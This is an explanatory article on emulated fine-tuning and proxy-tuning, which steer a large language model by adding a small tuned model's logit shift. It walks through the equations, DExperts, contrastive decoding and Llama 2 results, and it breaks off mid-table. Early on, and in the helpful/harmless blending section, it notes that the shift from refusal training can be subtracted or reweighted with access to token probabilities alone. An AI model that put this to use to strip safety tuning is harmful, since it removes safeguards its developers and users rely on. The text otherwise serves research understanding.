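# Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, and the attacks that reuse them

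## How the next-token scores of several models can be combined

Emulated fine-tuning (2023) and proxy-tuning (2024) are closely related methods for changing how a large language model behaves without changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they want, and this alters its parameters. Someone using either of the two methods instead takes a small model that has already been fine-tuned, measures how the fine-tuning shifted its predictions, and adds that shift to the large model's predictions as the large model generates text.

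The arithmetic matters for AI safety because training a model to refuse harmful requests is also fine-tuning, so someone else can subtract the shift it produces. Adding or subtracting a shift requires access to the large model's token probabilities but not to its parameters.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Tokens mostly coincide with words in English but tend to be shorter in other languages. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

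To produce text, a program samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been appended, for example, "the" has a probability of 0.77. A program can also take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so a modest change to the distribution at a few early steps can change the whole response.

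The network does not output probabilities directly. Its last layer produces a logit for each token: a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and the total by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits.

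Merchant and Levy (2025) point out in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that a token's logit and log-probability differ by a constant that depends on the preceding text and is the same for every token. Softmax removes this constant, so someone who can read only a model's log-probabilities can do the same calculation as someone who can read its logits and get the same result.

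Since exp(a + b) equals exp(a) times exp(b), adding two models' logits token by token multiplies their probabilities, and subtracting logits divides them. Softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Researchers call such a combination a product of experts. If either model gives a token a near-zero probability, the product nearly eliminates it, whereas an average would keep it as a plausible choice if the other model gave it a high probability.

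### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It has a great deal of factual knowledge, but it continues text, and a natural continuation of a question is often another question. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt et al., 2024) describes pretrained models as largely generating more questions or formatting tokens when given an instruction. Developers make a tuned model by fine-tuning a base model, for instance on hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers, or on examples of refusing harmful requests.

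There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes few of a model's predictions. This matters because if it changed most of them, the shift in a small model would be of little use to a large one. Hewitt and colleagues cite a finding by Lin and colleagues that about 78% of the tokens an instruction-following model picks are ones its base model would also have picked, and about 92% are among the base model's top three. But they caution that a strong chess engine may agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, and that the hard part is finding the other 5%.

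One test of how simple the adjustment can be used a "model" of three rules, written in about twenty lines of code. The rules slowly raise the score of the token that ends a response, lower the scores of a few unwanted tokens, and penalize words the response has already used. They contain no knowledge of any subject. Multiplying them into the distribution of the base model Llama-2-7B produced responses that beat those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B about 24% of the time. Parity would be 50%, so the rules recover only part of what tuning does, but base models alone won less than 10% of the time in a similar comparison in the same work.

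### The common equation

The tuning difference is a tuned model's log-probability for a token minus its base model's. It is positive where fine-tuning made the token likelier and negative where it made the token less likely. The difference is informative by itself: *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning by ranking tokens according to how often they show the largest changes. Emulated fine-tuning treats it as a reward. To steer a larger model, one adds it to that model's logits, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, do at every token:

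new distribution = softmax[large base + (small tuned − small base)]

The method multiplies the large base model's probability for each token by the small tuned model's probability divided by the small base model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, a ratio above 1 raises the token's probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio near 1 barely changes it. Some versions also raise the ratio to a power α, the steering weight, to strengthen or weaken the effect.

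The equation requires running three models at every step on the same text, including the tokens the combination has chosen so far. The wording around the question may differ, as Liu and colleagues give the tuned model the chat formatting it saw in training and give the base models plain text. For a large model with N parameters and two small ones with n each, Merchant and Levy put the computation per token at 2(N + 2n) operations, compared with 2N for the large model alone. Adding two 7-billion-parameter models therefore increases the computation by 20% for a 70-billion-parameter model and slightly more than doubles it for a 13-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, about 1.5 times for the 70-billion model and 2.4 times for the 13-billion one, mostly because they ran the three models one after another on the same hardware.

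All three models also need the same vocabulary. If one model has a single token for " world" and another builds the word from " wor" and "ld", their scores cannot be added token by token. This mostly restricted the method to models with a common tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, until Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how to combine models with different tokenizers in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. Their program finds every valid token sequence that could cover the text so far, groups the sequences by the next byte each would produce, and sums the probabilities in each group. Bytes are the same for every model, so the resulting scores can be combined. They steered the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from an unrelated family, OLMo 2. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, though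 the small tuned model scored only 51.9% by itself. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model.

The last requirement is that someone can read the large model's scores. Its parameters can stay private.

### A worked example

This example uses invented probabilities for the token that follows the question "What is the capital of Australia?" For simplicity, only three tokens can come next: "Canberra", "Sydney", and "What", which would start another question.

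| | Canberra | Sydney | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Small base | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Small tuned | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ratio, small tuned to small base | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Large base times ratio | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Result after rescaling | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

None of the three models answers the question well on its own. The large base model gives Canberra three times the probability of Sydney, but its most likely continuation is another question. The small tuned model nearly always answers, but it gives the two cities about equal probability. In the combination, the small pair's ratio of 0.125 nearly eliminates "What", so the combined model usually answers. The ratio is 4.5 for both Canberra and Sydney, which leaves the large model's three-to-one odds unchanged.

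The small models can be wrong about Australia's capital without affecting the result, provided the error is the same before and after tuning, because dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the base model's cancels whatever the two share. Suppose the small base model gives Canberra 0.05 and Sydney 0.15, and the small tuned model gives them 0.225 and 0.675. Both models now rate Sydney three times as likely as Canberra, but the ratio of tuned to base probability is still 4.5 for each city, so the combined probability of Canberra is still 0.72.

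The ratio cannot cancel an error introduced by the tuning itself. If fine-tuning had taught the small model to say "Sydney", the ratio for Sydney would rise and the large model would inherit the mistake. Mismatched formatting causes a similar problem. Merchant and Levy use the equation to make a model forget, with one small model tuned on the material to be kept and another on the material to be dropped. They warn that if the small models tend to produce a different layout from the large model, such as a ticker symbol straight after "1.", the difference between the small models' scores at that step may be diluted or pure noise. The problem is worse if only one of the small models closely matches the large model, because the differences then don't cancel and the output can become unstable.

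### Experts and anti-experts

The equation comes from DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a method for controlling the tone of generated text that was introduced three years before proxy-tuning. The proxy-tuning paper also credits a 2019 study of machine translation with briefly exploring the idea. DExperts adds the logits of an "expert", a model of desirable text, and subtracts those of an "anti-expert", a model deliberately tuned on undesirable text. Proxy-tuning instead subtracts the logits of the small base model, which is the starting point for tuning.

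For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and another copy on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They used the pair to steer GPT-2 Large as it generated 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 innocuous prompts, and an automatic classifier judged toxicity. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic was 0.520 without steering and 0.128 with DExperts. A pair built on the smallest GPT-2 reduced it slightly further, to 0.118, but the resulting text was less fluent by an automatic measure.

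Comparisons with partial versions of DExperts show that most of the drop in toxicity came from subtracting the toxic model, and very little from adding the non-toxic expert. The expert writing alone scored 0.464, barely better than ordinary GPT-2, while subtracting the toxic model with no separate expert lowered the score to 0.191. Human raters comparing single continuations found a smaller gain. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and rated the two equally fluent. The gain was probably smaller because most single continuations of an innocuous prompt are harmless, whereas the automatic measure counts the worst of 25.

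The same method can control sentiment. Combining scores from a model tuned on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another tuned on about 4,000 negative ones raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed a related technique in *Contrastive Decoding* that requires no fine-tuning. It subtracts a small base model's log-probabilities from a large one's and picks the tokens with the biggest difference. The reasoning is that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so tokens the small model favors too strongly should be marked down. Human evaluators preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the likeliest tokens.

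Subtraction alone can score implausible tokens too high and obvious ones too low. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the nonsense token "NetMessage" gets the best score because the large model gives it a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gives it one tens of thousands of times lower. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so the difference is close to zero and the correct token scores badly. Li and colleagues fix both problems by considering only tokens that the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top token. The common equation is partly protected because it multiplies a third model's probability by the ratio instead of using the ratio alone. A ratio as extreme as the one for "NetMessage" would raise a token's probability from 3 in a billion to only about 1 in 10,000.

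The common equation already contains contrastive decoding. Liu and colleagues point out that its terms can be regrouped as small tuned + (large base − small base), which starts from the small tuned model and adds what the larger scale of pretraining contributes. In the Canberra example, that contribution triples the weight of "Canberra", leaves "Sydney" unchanged and cuts "What" by a quarter. Applying it to the small tuned model's probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and normalizing gives the same result as before, 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04.

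## Emulated fine-tuning: a tuned model as a base model plus a reward

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect that adding one model's tuning difference to another model's logits will work. The paper describes fine-tuning as maximizing a reward and shows that the tuning difference can stand in for that reward. The difference can then steer a base model of another size toward the same reward. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning, and they wanted it partly to find out which abilities a model gets from pretraining and which from tuning.

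### Fine-tuning as reward maximization

Developers tune many chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward function r(y), which gives a number for how good the response y is, given the prompt. Then they train the model to produce responses with high reward.

Reward alone is a bad target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximize reward would end up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

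maximize: average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(tuned ‖ base) = sum over all responses y of tuned(y) × log[tuned(y) / base(y)]

This is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over the responses the tuned model produces. It is zero if the models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model favors responses that the base model rarely gives. β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the base model. In practice the starting model has often already had some supervised tuning, but Mitchell and colleagues use the pretrained base model.

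The problem has an exact solution:

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence between the tuned model and the distribution on the right-hand side, minus log Z. Z does not depend on the tuned model, so only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical.

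Suppose a base model has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 1. If β is 1, the second response's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.54, and after rescaling its probability is 0.40. If β is 10, the penalty dominates and the probability rises only to 0.22. If β is 0.1, the probability exceeds 0.999. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

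### From a tuned model back to a reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β × log[tuned(y) / base(y)] + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cannot change which response has the higher reward. Dropping it leaves β times the tuning difference for the whole response. Rafailov and colleagues used this inversion to train models directly on human comparisons, without fitting a separate reward function.

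Mitchell and colleagues apply the solution to any tuned model, however its developers trained it. If the reward is log(tuned/base) and β is 1, the solution gives base × (tuned/base), which is the tuned model, with Z equal to 1. Every tuned model is therefore the best possible model for some reward, even if it never went through reinforcement learning. This was the case for two of the three model families in their experiments, whose developers trained them to imitate chatbot conversations.

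The identity holds for almost any pair of models, so we can't learn anything about how fine-tuning works from it alone. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the reward recovered from an arbitrary language model may not be smooth or well-behaved. The method is testable only when someone applies the reward from one pair of models to a different base model.

### Changing the size of one part

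That is the next step. The base model comes from one size and the reward from another:

emulated(y) = large base(y) × [small tuned(y) / small base(y)] / Z

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the swap as solving the original problem again with a new base model in the KL penalty. The emulated model is thus the best compromise between maximizing the reward implicit in the small model's tuning and staying close to the large base model. It matches the result of fine-tuning the large model only if that training would have instilled the same reward.

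The derivation also explains what the steering weight α does. Setting α to 2 doubles the tuning difference, which for whole responses has the same effect as keeping the reward unchanged and halving the penalty β.

Up-scaling combines a large base model with a small pair's reward. Down-scaling does the reverse, adding a large pair's reward to a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it could run the large tuned model instead, but it lets researchers increase the scale of fine-tuning while holding the scale of pretraining fixed.

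### The per-token approximation

The exact formula applies to whole responses. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time and rescale at each step. This gives the common equation from the previous section, which only approximates the exact formula, as a small invented example shows.

A large base model starts its response with *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5. After *a* it continues with *x* (0.9) or *y* (0.1), and after *b* only *z* can follow. The small base and small tuned models assign the same probabilities except after *a*, where tuning changed *x* and *y* from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's is then 1.8 for *x*, 0.2 for *y* and 1 everywhere else.

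| Response | Large base | Ratio | Product | Exact formula | Per-token sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a x* | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| *a y* | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *b z* | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Under the exact formula, the output starts with *a* 62% of the time, compared with 50% under per-token sampling. The small models agree on the first token, so per-token sampling does not change the large model's even split. The exact formula favors *a* because the large model usually follows it with *x*, which tuning rewards. Averaged over the large model's continuations, the ratio after *a* is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. The exact formula multiplies the weight of *a* by this factor, whereas per-token sampling divides it out when it rescales the second token's probabilities.

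The gap disappears when the models are the same size. The small base model follows *a* with *x* half the time, so the average ratio is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and both procedures start with *a* 50% of the time. This holds in general because multiplying a base model by its own tuned-to-base ratio returns the tuned model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain why by showing that the per-token log ratio already includes the expected reward from later tokens. In emulated fine-tuning, however, that expected reward is the small model's, and the large model may be more or less likely to produce the rewarded continuations.

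The gap can be large with real models. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" by its predictions for "My favorite author is", hoping to get people who are both. Token-by-token multiplication gave too much weight to "a great guy", whose every word is plausible after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gave results that correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The token-by-token results had a correlation of 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment involved no tuned model, so it does not measure the error in emulated fine-tuning.

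A closer test comes from *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In this method, the large model writes several short chunks of text, and the search scores each by the small pair's tuning difference and continues from the best ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the method with emulated fine-tuning, using a small GPT-2 pair to steer larger GPT-2 models. Emulated fine-tuning was better at making film reviews positive when its steering weight was 4, the best of the five values they tried. The search was better at summarizing Reddit posts. They suggest that changing sentiment mostly means swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. The search also considered 16 candidate chunks at a time, so some of its advantage may come from the extra sampling.

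### Blending rewards and saving time

Two goals of tuning can conflict. A reply to "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" can hardly be both helpful and harmless, and ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance during training. Mitchell and colleagues moved that choice to the moment of generation. They tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, and mixed the two rewards:

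blended reward = λ × log(helpful / base) + (1 − λ) × log(harmless / base)

At λ = 1 only helpfulness counts, and at λ = 0 only harmlessness does. When the same 7B model also serves as the base being steered, its log-probabilities cancel, leaving a weighted average of the two tuned models' log-probabilities. Varying λ produced a smooth trade-off, as scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. Replacing the 7B base with the 70B one improved the trade-off, giving more helpful responses at the same rate of harmful ones. Changing λ requires no retraining, so whoever runs the generation program sets the balance.

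Running three models for every token is slow, but speculative decoding works well with up-scaling and makes it faster. The small tuned model writes a block of several tokens, then the two base models process the whole block in one pass each, which is much faster than going token by token. The program computes what the combined model would have chosen at each position, keeps the block up to the first disagreement, and resumes from there. The output is the same as it would be without speculative decoding.

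The saving depends on how often the small tuned model's choice of token is kept. Up-scaling barely changes most tokens but changes a few a great deal. In a response about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, from the 2023 preprint by Mitchell and colleagues, the clearest changes were at a digit of the estimate and at the word "weight". Speculative decoding in blocks of eight tokens raised speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of prompts, roughly a 2.5-fold gain, and from 6.0 to 13.8 on another. The 70B chat model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, which could speed it up too.

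### Enlarging pretraining and tuning separately

The main experiment used the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon model families, all from 2023. The small models all had 7 billion parameters. The large ones had 70 billion in Llama-2 and 180 billion in Falcon. In Llama-1, the large base model had 65 billion, but the largest available tuned version, Vicuna, had 33 billion. In each family, Mitchell and colleagues compared the small tuned model, the large tuned model, an up-scaled combination and a down-scaled one.

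All four answered 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless set (HH) contains everyday requests, such as film recommendations, and ELI5 contains questions about science, history and daily life from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it. The table rescales these results so that the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1.

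| Models and prompts | Up-scaled, factuality | Up-scaled, helpfulness | Down-scaled, factuality | Down-scaled, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, HH | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2, HH | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Falcon, HH | 0.58 | 0.25 | −2.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama-1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −1.53 | 0.64 |
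| Published average | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

On average, up-scaling recovered nearly 70% of the factuality gain from moving to the large tuned model, but only 30% of the helpfulness gain. Down-scaling recovered 73% of the helpfulness gain. Scaling up pretraining therefore mostly improved factuality, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

The average for down-scaled factuality is less reliable. The six results average 0.31 only if the two negative Falcon scores count as zero; otherwise the average is −0.35. Adding the large Falcon pair's tuning difference to the small base model made its answers much less accurate than the small tuned model's. Mitchell and colleagues had to run the 180B models at reduced numerical precision for this test, which may have contributed, and a narrow gap between the small and large tuned models would also exaggerate the scores. Correcting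 the average strengthens the case that a small base model limits factual accuracy. The Llama-1 results on ELI5 are evidence against this, because scaling up tuning improved factuality more than scaling up pretraining did.

Automated tests can score programming problems without a judge. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Llama-2-7B-chat solved 12.8% and the 70B chat model 28.0%. Up-scaling reached 22.0%, but the 70B base model solved 20.7% without any tuning difference added, so most of the gain over the small chat model came from the large base model. Multiplying the difference between the large and small base models by 1.5 raised the result to 25.6%, or 84% of the way from the small chat model to the large one. On ELI5, the same amplification reduced factual errors but made responses somewhat less helpful.

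Mitchell and colleagues also tried to guard against extreme ratios on improbable tokens, the same problem as in the "NetMessage" example for contrastive decoding. Their filter applies the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's only to tokens to which the small tuned model assigns high probability. Errors per response fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the mildest setting but rose to about 0.35 at the two stricter ones.

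### How reliable the judge was

The factuality results depend on GPT-4's ability to spot errors. To test this ability, Mitchell and colleagues took 100 responses from another Falcon model and had both GPT-4 and paid crowdworkers label whether each contained any factual error. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on 61% of the responses. The researchers chose this model because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its responses, so a labeler guessing at random would have agreed with GPT-4 about 50% of the time.

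They then labeled 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers were correct whenever they agreed, this rate implies that GPT-4 was right on about 91% of the responses and the crowdworkers on about 70%. Any shared mistakes would lower both figures. The sample is small, and the people who labeled it had invented the method being tested.

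The check supports using GPT-4 over hurried crowdworkers for this task. Random mistakes matter less in the main experiment because it averages over hundreds of responses, but a consistent bias toward one system's style would not average out. The crowdworkers did not assess helpfulness, so that half of the result depends only on GPT-4's judgment.

### Knowledge from pretraining, behavior from tuning

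The experiments support a weaker version of a view many researchers hold, that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and tuning only selects how to use it. In these models, applying a small model's tuning difference to a large base model left much of the large model's factual advantage intact. Large-scale tuning still contributed something, because up-scaling fell short of the large tuned model in nearly every comparison, though some of that shortfall may come from the per-token approximation. The derivation cannot support the view, because it attributes the base model's predictions to pretraining and any changes to tuning by definition.

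*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim more precise by measuring how long a program must be, counting any data or parameters it contains, to bring a given model to a given level of performance. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to bring models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to a strong level. But reaching the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and tuning shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. On this account, pretraining makes a skill reachable, and tuning greatly reduces the additional information needed to reach it. The paper also cites critics who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with substantial further tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only selects a format.

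The kind of tuning also matters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild reasoning models by adding a few interpretable components to their base models. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the performance gain on mathematics problems. It recovered far less for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, which suggests that their tuning had added more than the ability to choose when to use existing skills. Both kinds of tuning difference can still help a larger model reason, as *RAST* (2025) reports for reinforcement learning and *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports for imitation.

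The division is also incomplete inside the network. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that tuning leaves facts stored in the same places, but adapts existing representations of knowledge and creates some new ones. Tuning barely changed the internal direction associated with truthfulness. It did change the direction associated with refusing requests, and the base model's refusal direction had only limited effect in the tuned model.

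## Proxy-tuning: steering a large model with a small tuned one

Mitchell and colleagues used the shared equation mainly to separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. At about the same time, Liu and colleagues used it as a practical substitute for fine-tuning, for people who can't afford to train a large model or can't obtain its parameters. They called the method proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks. They also extended it from chat models to programming, single tasks and recent news, and tried it on a model they could reach only through an API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a company's model.

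### Results with Llama 2

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added the tuning difference between Llama-2-7B-chat and its base model to the 13B and 70B base models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the experiment's scores are now useful only for comparing tuning methods.

AlpacaFarm is a set of 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 judged how often a model's response beat one from an older OpenAI model. GSM, also known as GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems. A ToxiGen prompt lists hateful sentences about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the model's continuation is toxic too. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Liu and colleagues tested it in both multiple-choice and free-form formats, and counted a free-form answer only if it was true and informative. The last column of the table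 gives the share of the gap between the 70B base and chat models that proxy-tuning closed.

| Test (scores in %) | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
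| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap at 13B and 88% at 70B, averaged over the five tests. (The rounded scores in the table give 87%.) Results varied widely between tests, and the baseline is very low because base models often don't answer the question. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closed 76% of the gap at 70B. On the stricter scale from the previous section, where the small chat model scores 0 and the large one 1, proxy-tuning reached 0.70 on AlpacaFarm, 0.31 on GSM and 0.27 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. It beat the small chat model on every test with room for improvement, but on mathematics it did much worse than tuning the large model directly.

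On open-ended TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers more often than the chat model (92.3% vs. 85.8%) and informative answers slightly less often (92.8% vs. 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's parameters alone may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. This is hard to reconcile with the multiple-choice results, where the chat model led by nine points. If direct tuning had erased knowledge, the chat model should do worse on both versions of the test.

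### Code and single tasks

For programming, the small tuned model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on code. Liu and colleagues measured how likely a model was to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | HumanEval | DS-1000 (data science) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
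| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning improved both base models, but in three of the four comparisons the small code model alone did better than the proxy-tuned model. The exception was HumanEval at 70B, where adding the larger model gained less than two points. Liu and colleagues regroup the equation to show that it adds the contribution of larger-scale general pretraining to the small code model. They hypothesize that this contribution no longer helps a model that has already specialized. Scale still helps, since the directly tuned 70B code model scored 20 points above the 7B one on HumanEval. The benefit seems to come from training the larger model on code, which the equation can't reproduce.

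Proxy-tuning did better with narrower tasks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on 7,500 GSM problems. The trivia model scored 55.8% alone and raised the 70B base model's score from 45.2% to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% from fully fine-tuning the 70B model. The mathematics model scored 40.6% alone and raised the 70B base model's score from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% from full fine-tuning. The GSM training solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, a format that only the small tuned model had been trained on. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions used this format, so the tuning difference can make even very unlikely tokens the top choice.

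Someone who has the large model's parameters can often do better with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by training only a small set of added parameters. At 70B, LoRA scored 75.3% on TriviaQA and 63.0% on GSM, both well above proxy-tuning, but it took about 15 times as long to train as the small model on the same hardware. At 13B, LoRA beat proxy-tuning by 10 points on TriviaQA and trailed it by 11.5 on GSM.

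### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues found that applying the chat tuning difference changed the base model's top choice for only 13.5% of tokens on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, with the other tests in between. The changes were most common at the start of a response, but steering only the first few tokens did not work well because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once the steering stopped.

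On a GSM problem about how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs, the 13B base model wrongly answered "$16", while the proxy-tuned model wrote out equations such as "16 − 3 = 13" and reached the correct $18. Across GSM, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of such equations, where the model has to decide what to calculate, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one value is correct. On TruthfulQA, the tokens it promoted most appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

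Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, with less effect on knowledge. The equation result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that has written "16 − 3 =" may already give "13" a high probability, which leaves tuning little room to increase it. The TruthfulQA phrases don't have this problem, but they show only the largest changes.

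### The steering weight

In these experiments the tuning difference counts once. The steering weight α makes its influence adjustable:

new distribution = softmax[large base + α × (small tuned − small base)]

At α = 0 the large base model is unchanged, and at α = 1 the formula is ordinary proxy-tuning. α is an exponent on the ratios, so setting it to 1/2 in the Canberra example replaces 4.5, 4.5 and 0.125 with their square roots, 2.12, 2.12 and 0.35. Multiplying these by the large base model's probabilities and rescaling gives 0.60 for "Canberra", 0.20 for "Sydney" and 0.20 for "What". The combined model is now five times as likely to start another question as it was at α = 1. Setting α to 2 nearly eliminates "What" and gives 0.75 for "Canberra" and 0.25 for "Sydney", so the odds between the two cities remain three to one.

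Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on open-ended TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, then declined. They suggest that a little instruction tuning helps a model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. An operator can therefore adjust α to make the model more cautious or more forthcoming without further training.

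### Transferring long reasoning

Since 2024, developers have tuned many models to reason at length before answering, which includes trying several approaches and checking their own work. This is a harder test for token-by-token steering than chat style, because the reasoning has to stay coherent over thousands of tokens. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, published in July 2026, applies the common equation to long reasoning with a method called ThinkLogit. The small tuned model has 1.5 billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. The researchers added its tuning difference to Qwen2.5-32B, a model 21 times larger that had no such training.

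| Test (average % correct) | Small reasoning model | 32B model | 32B with ThinkLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
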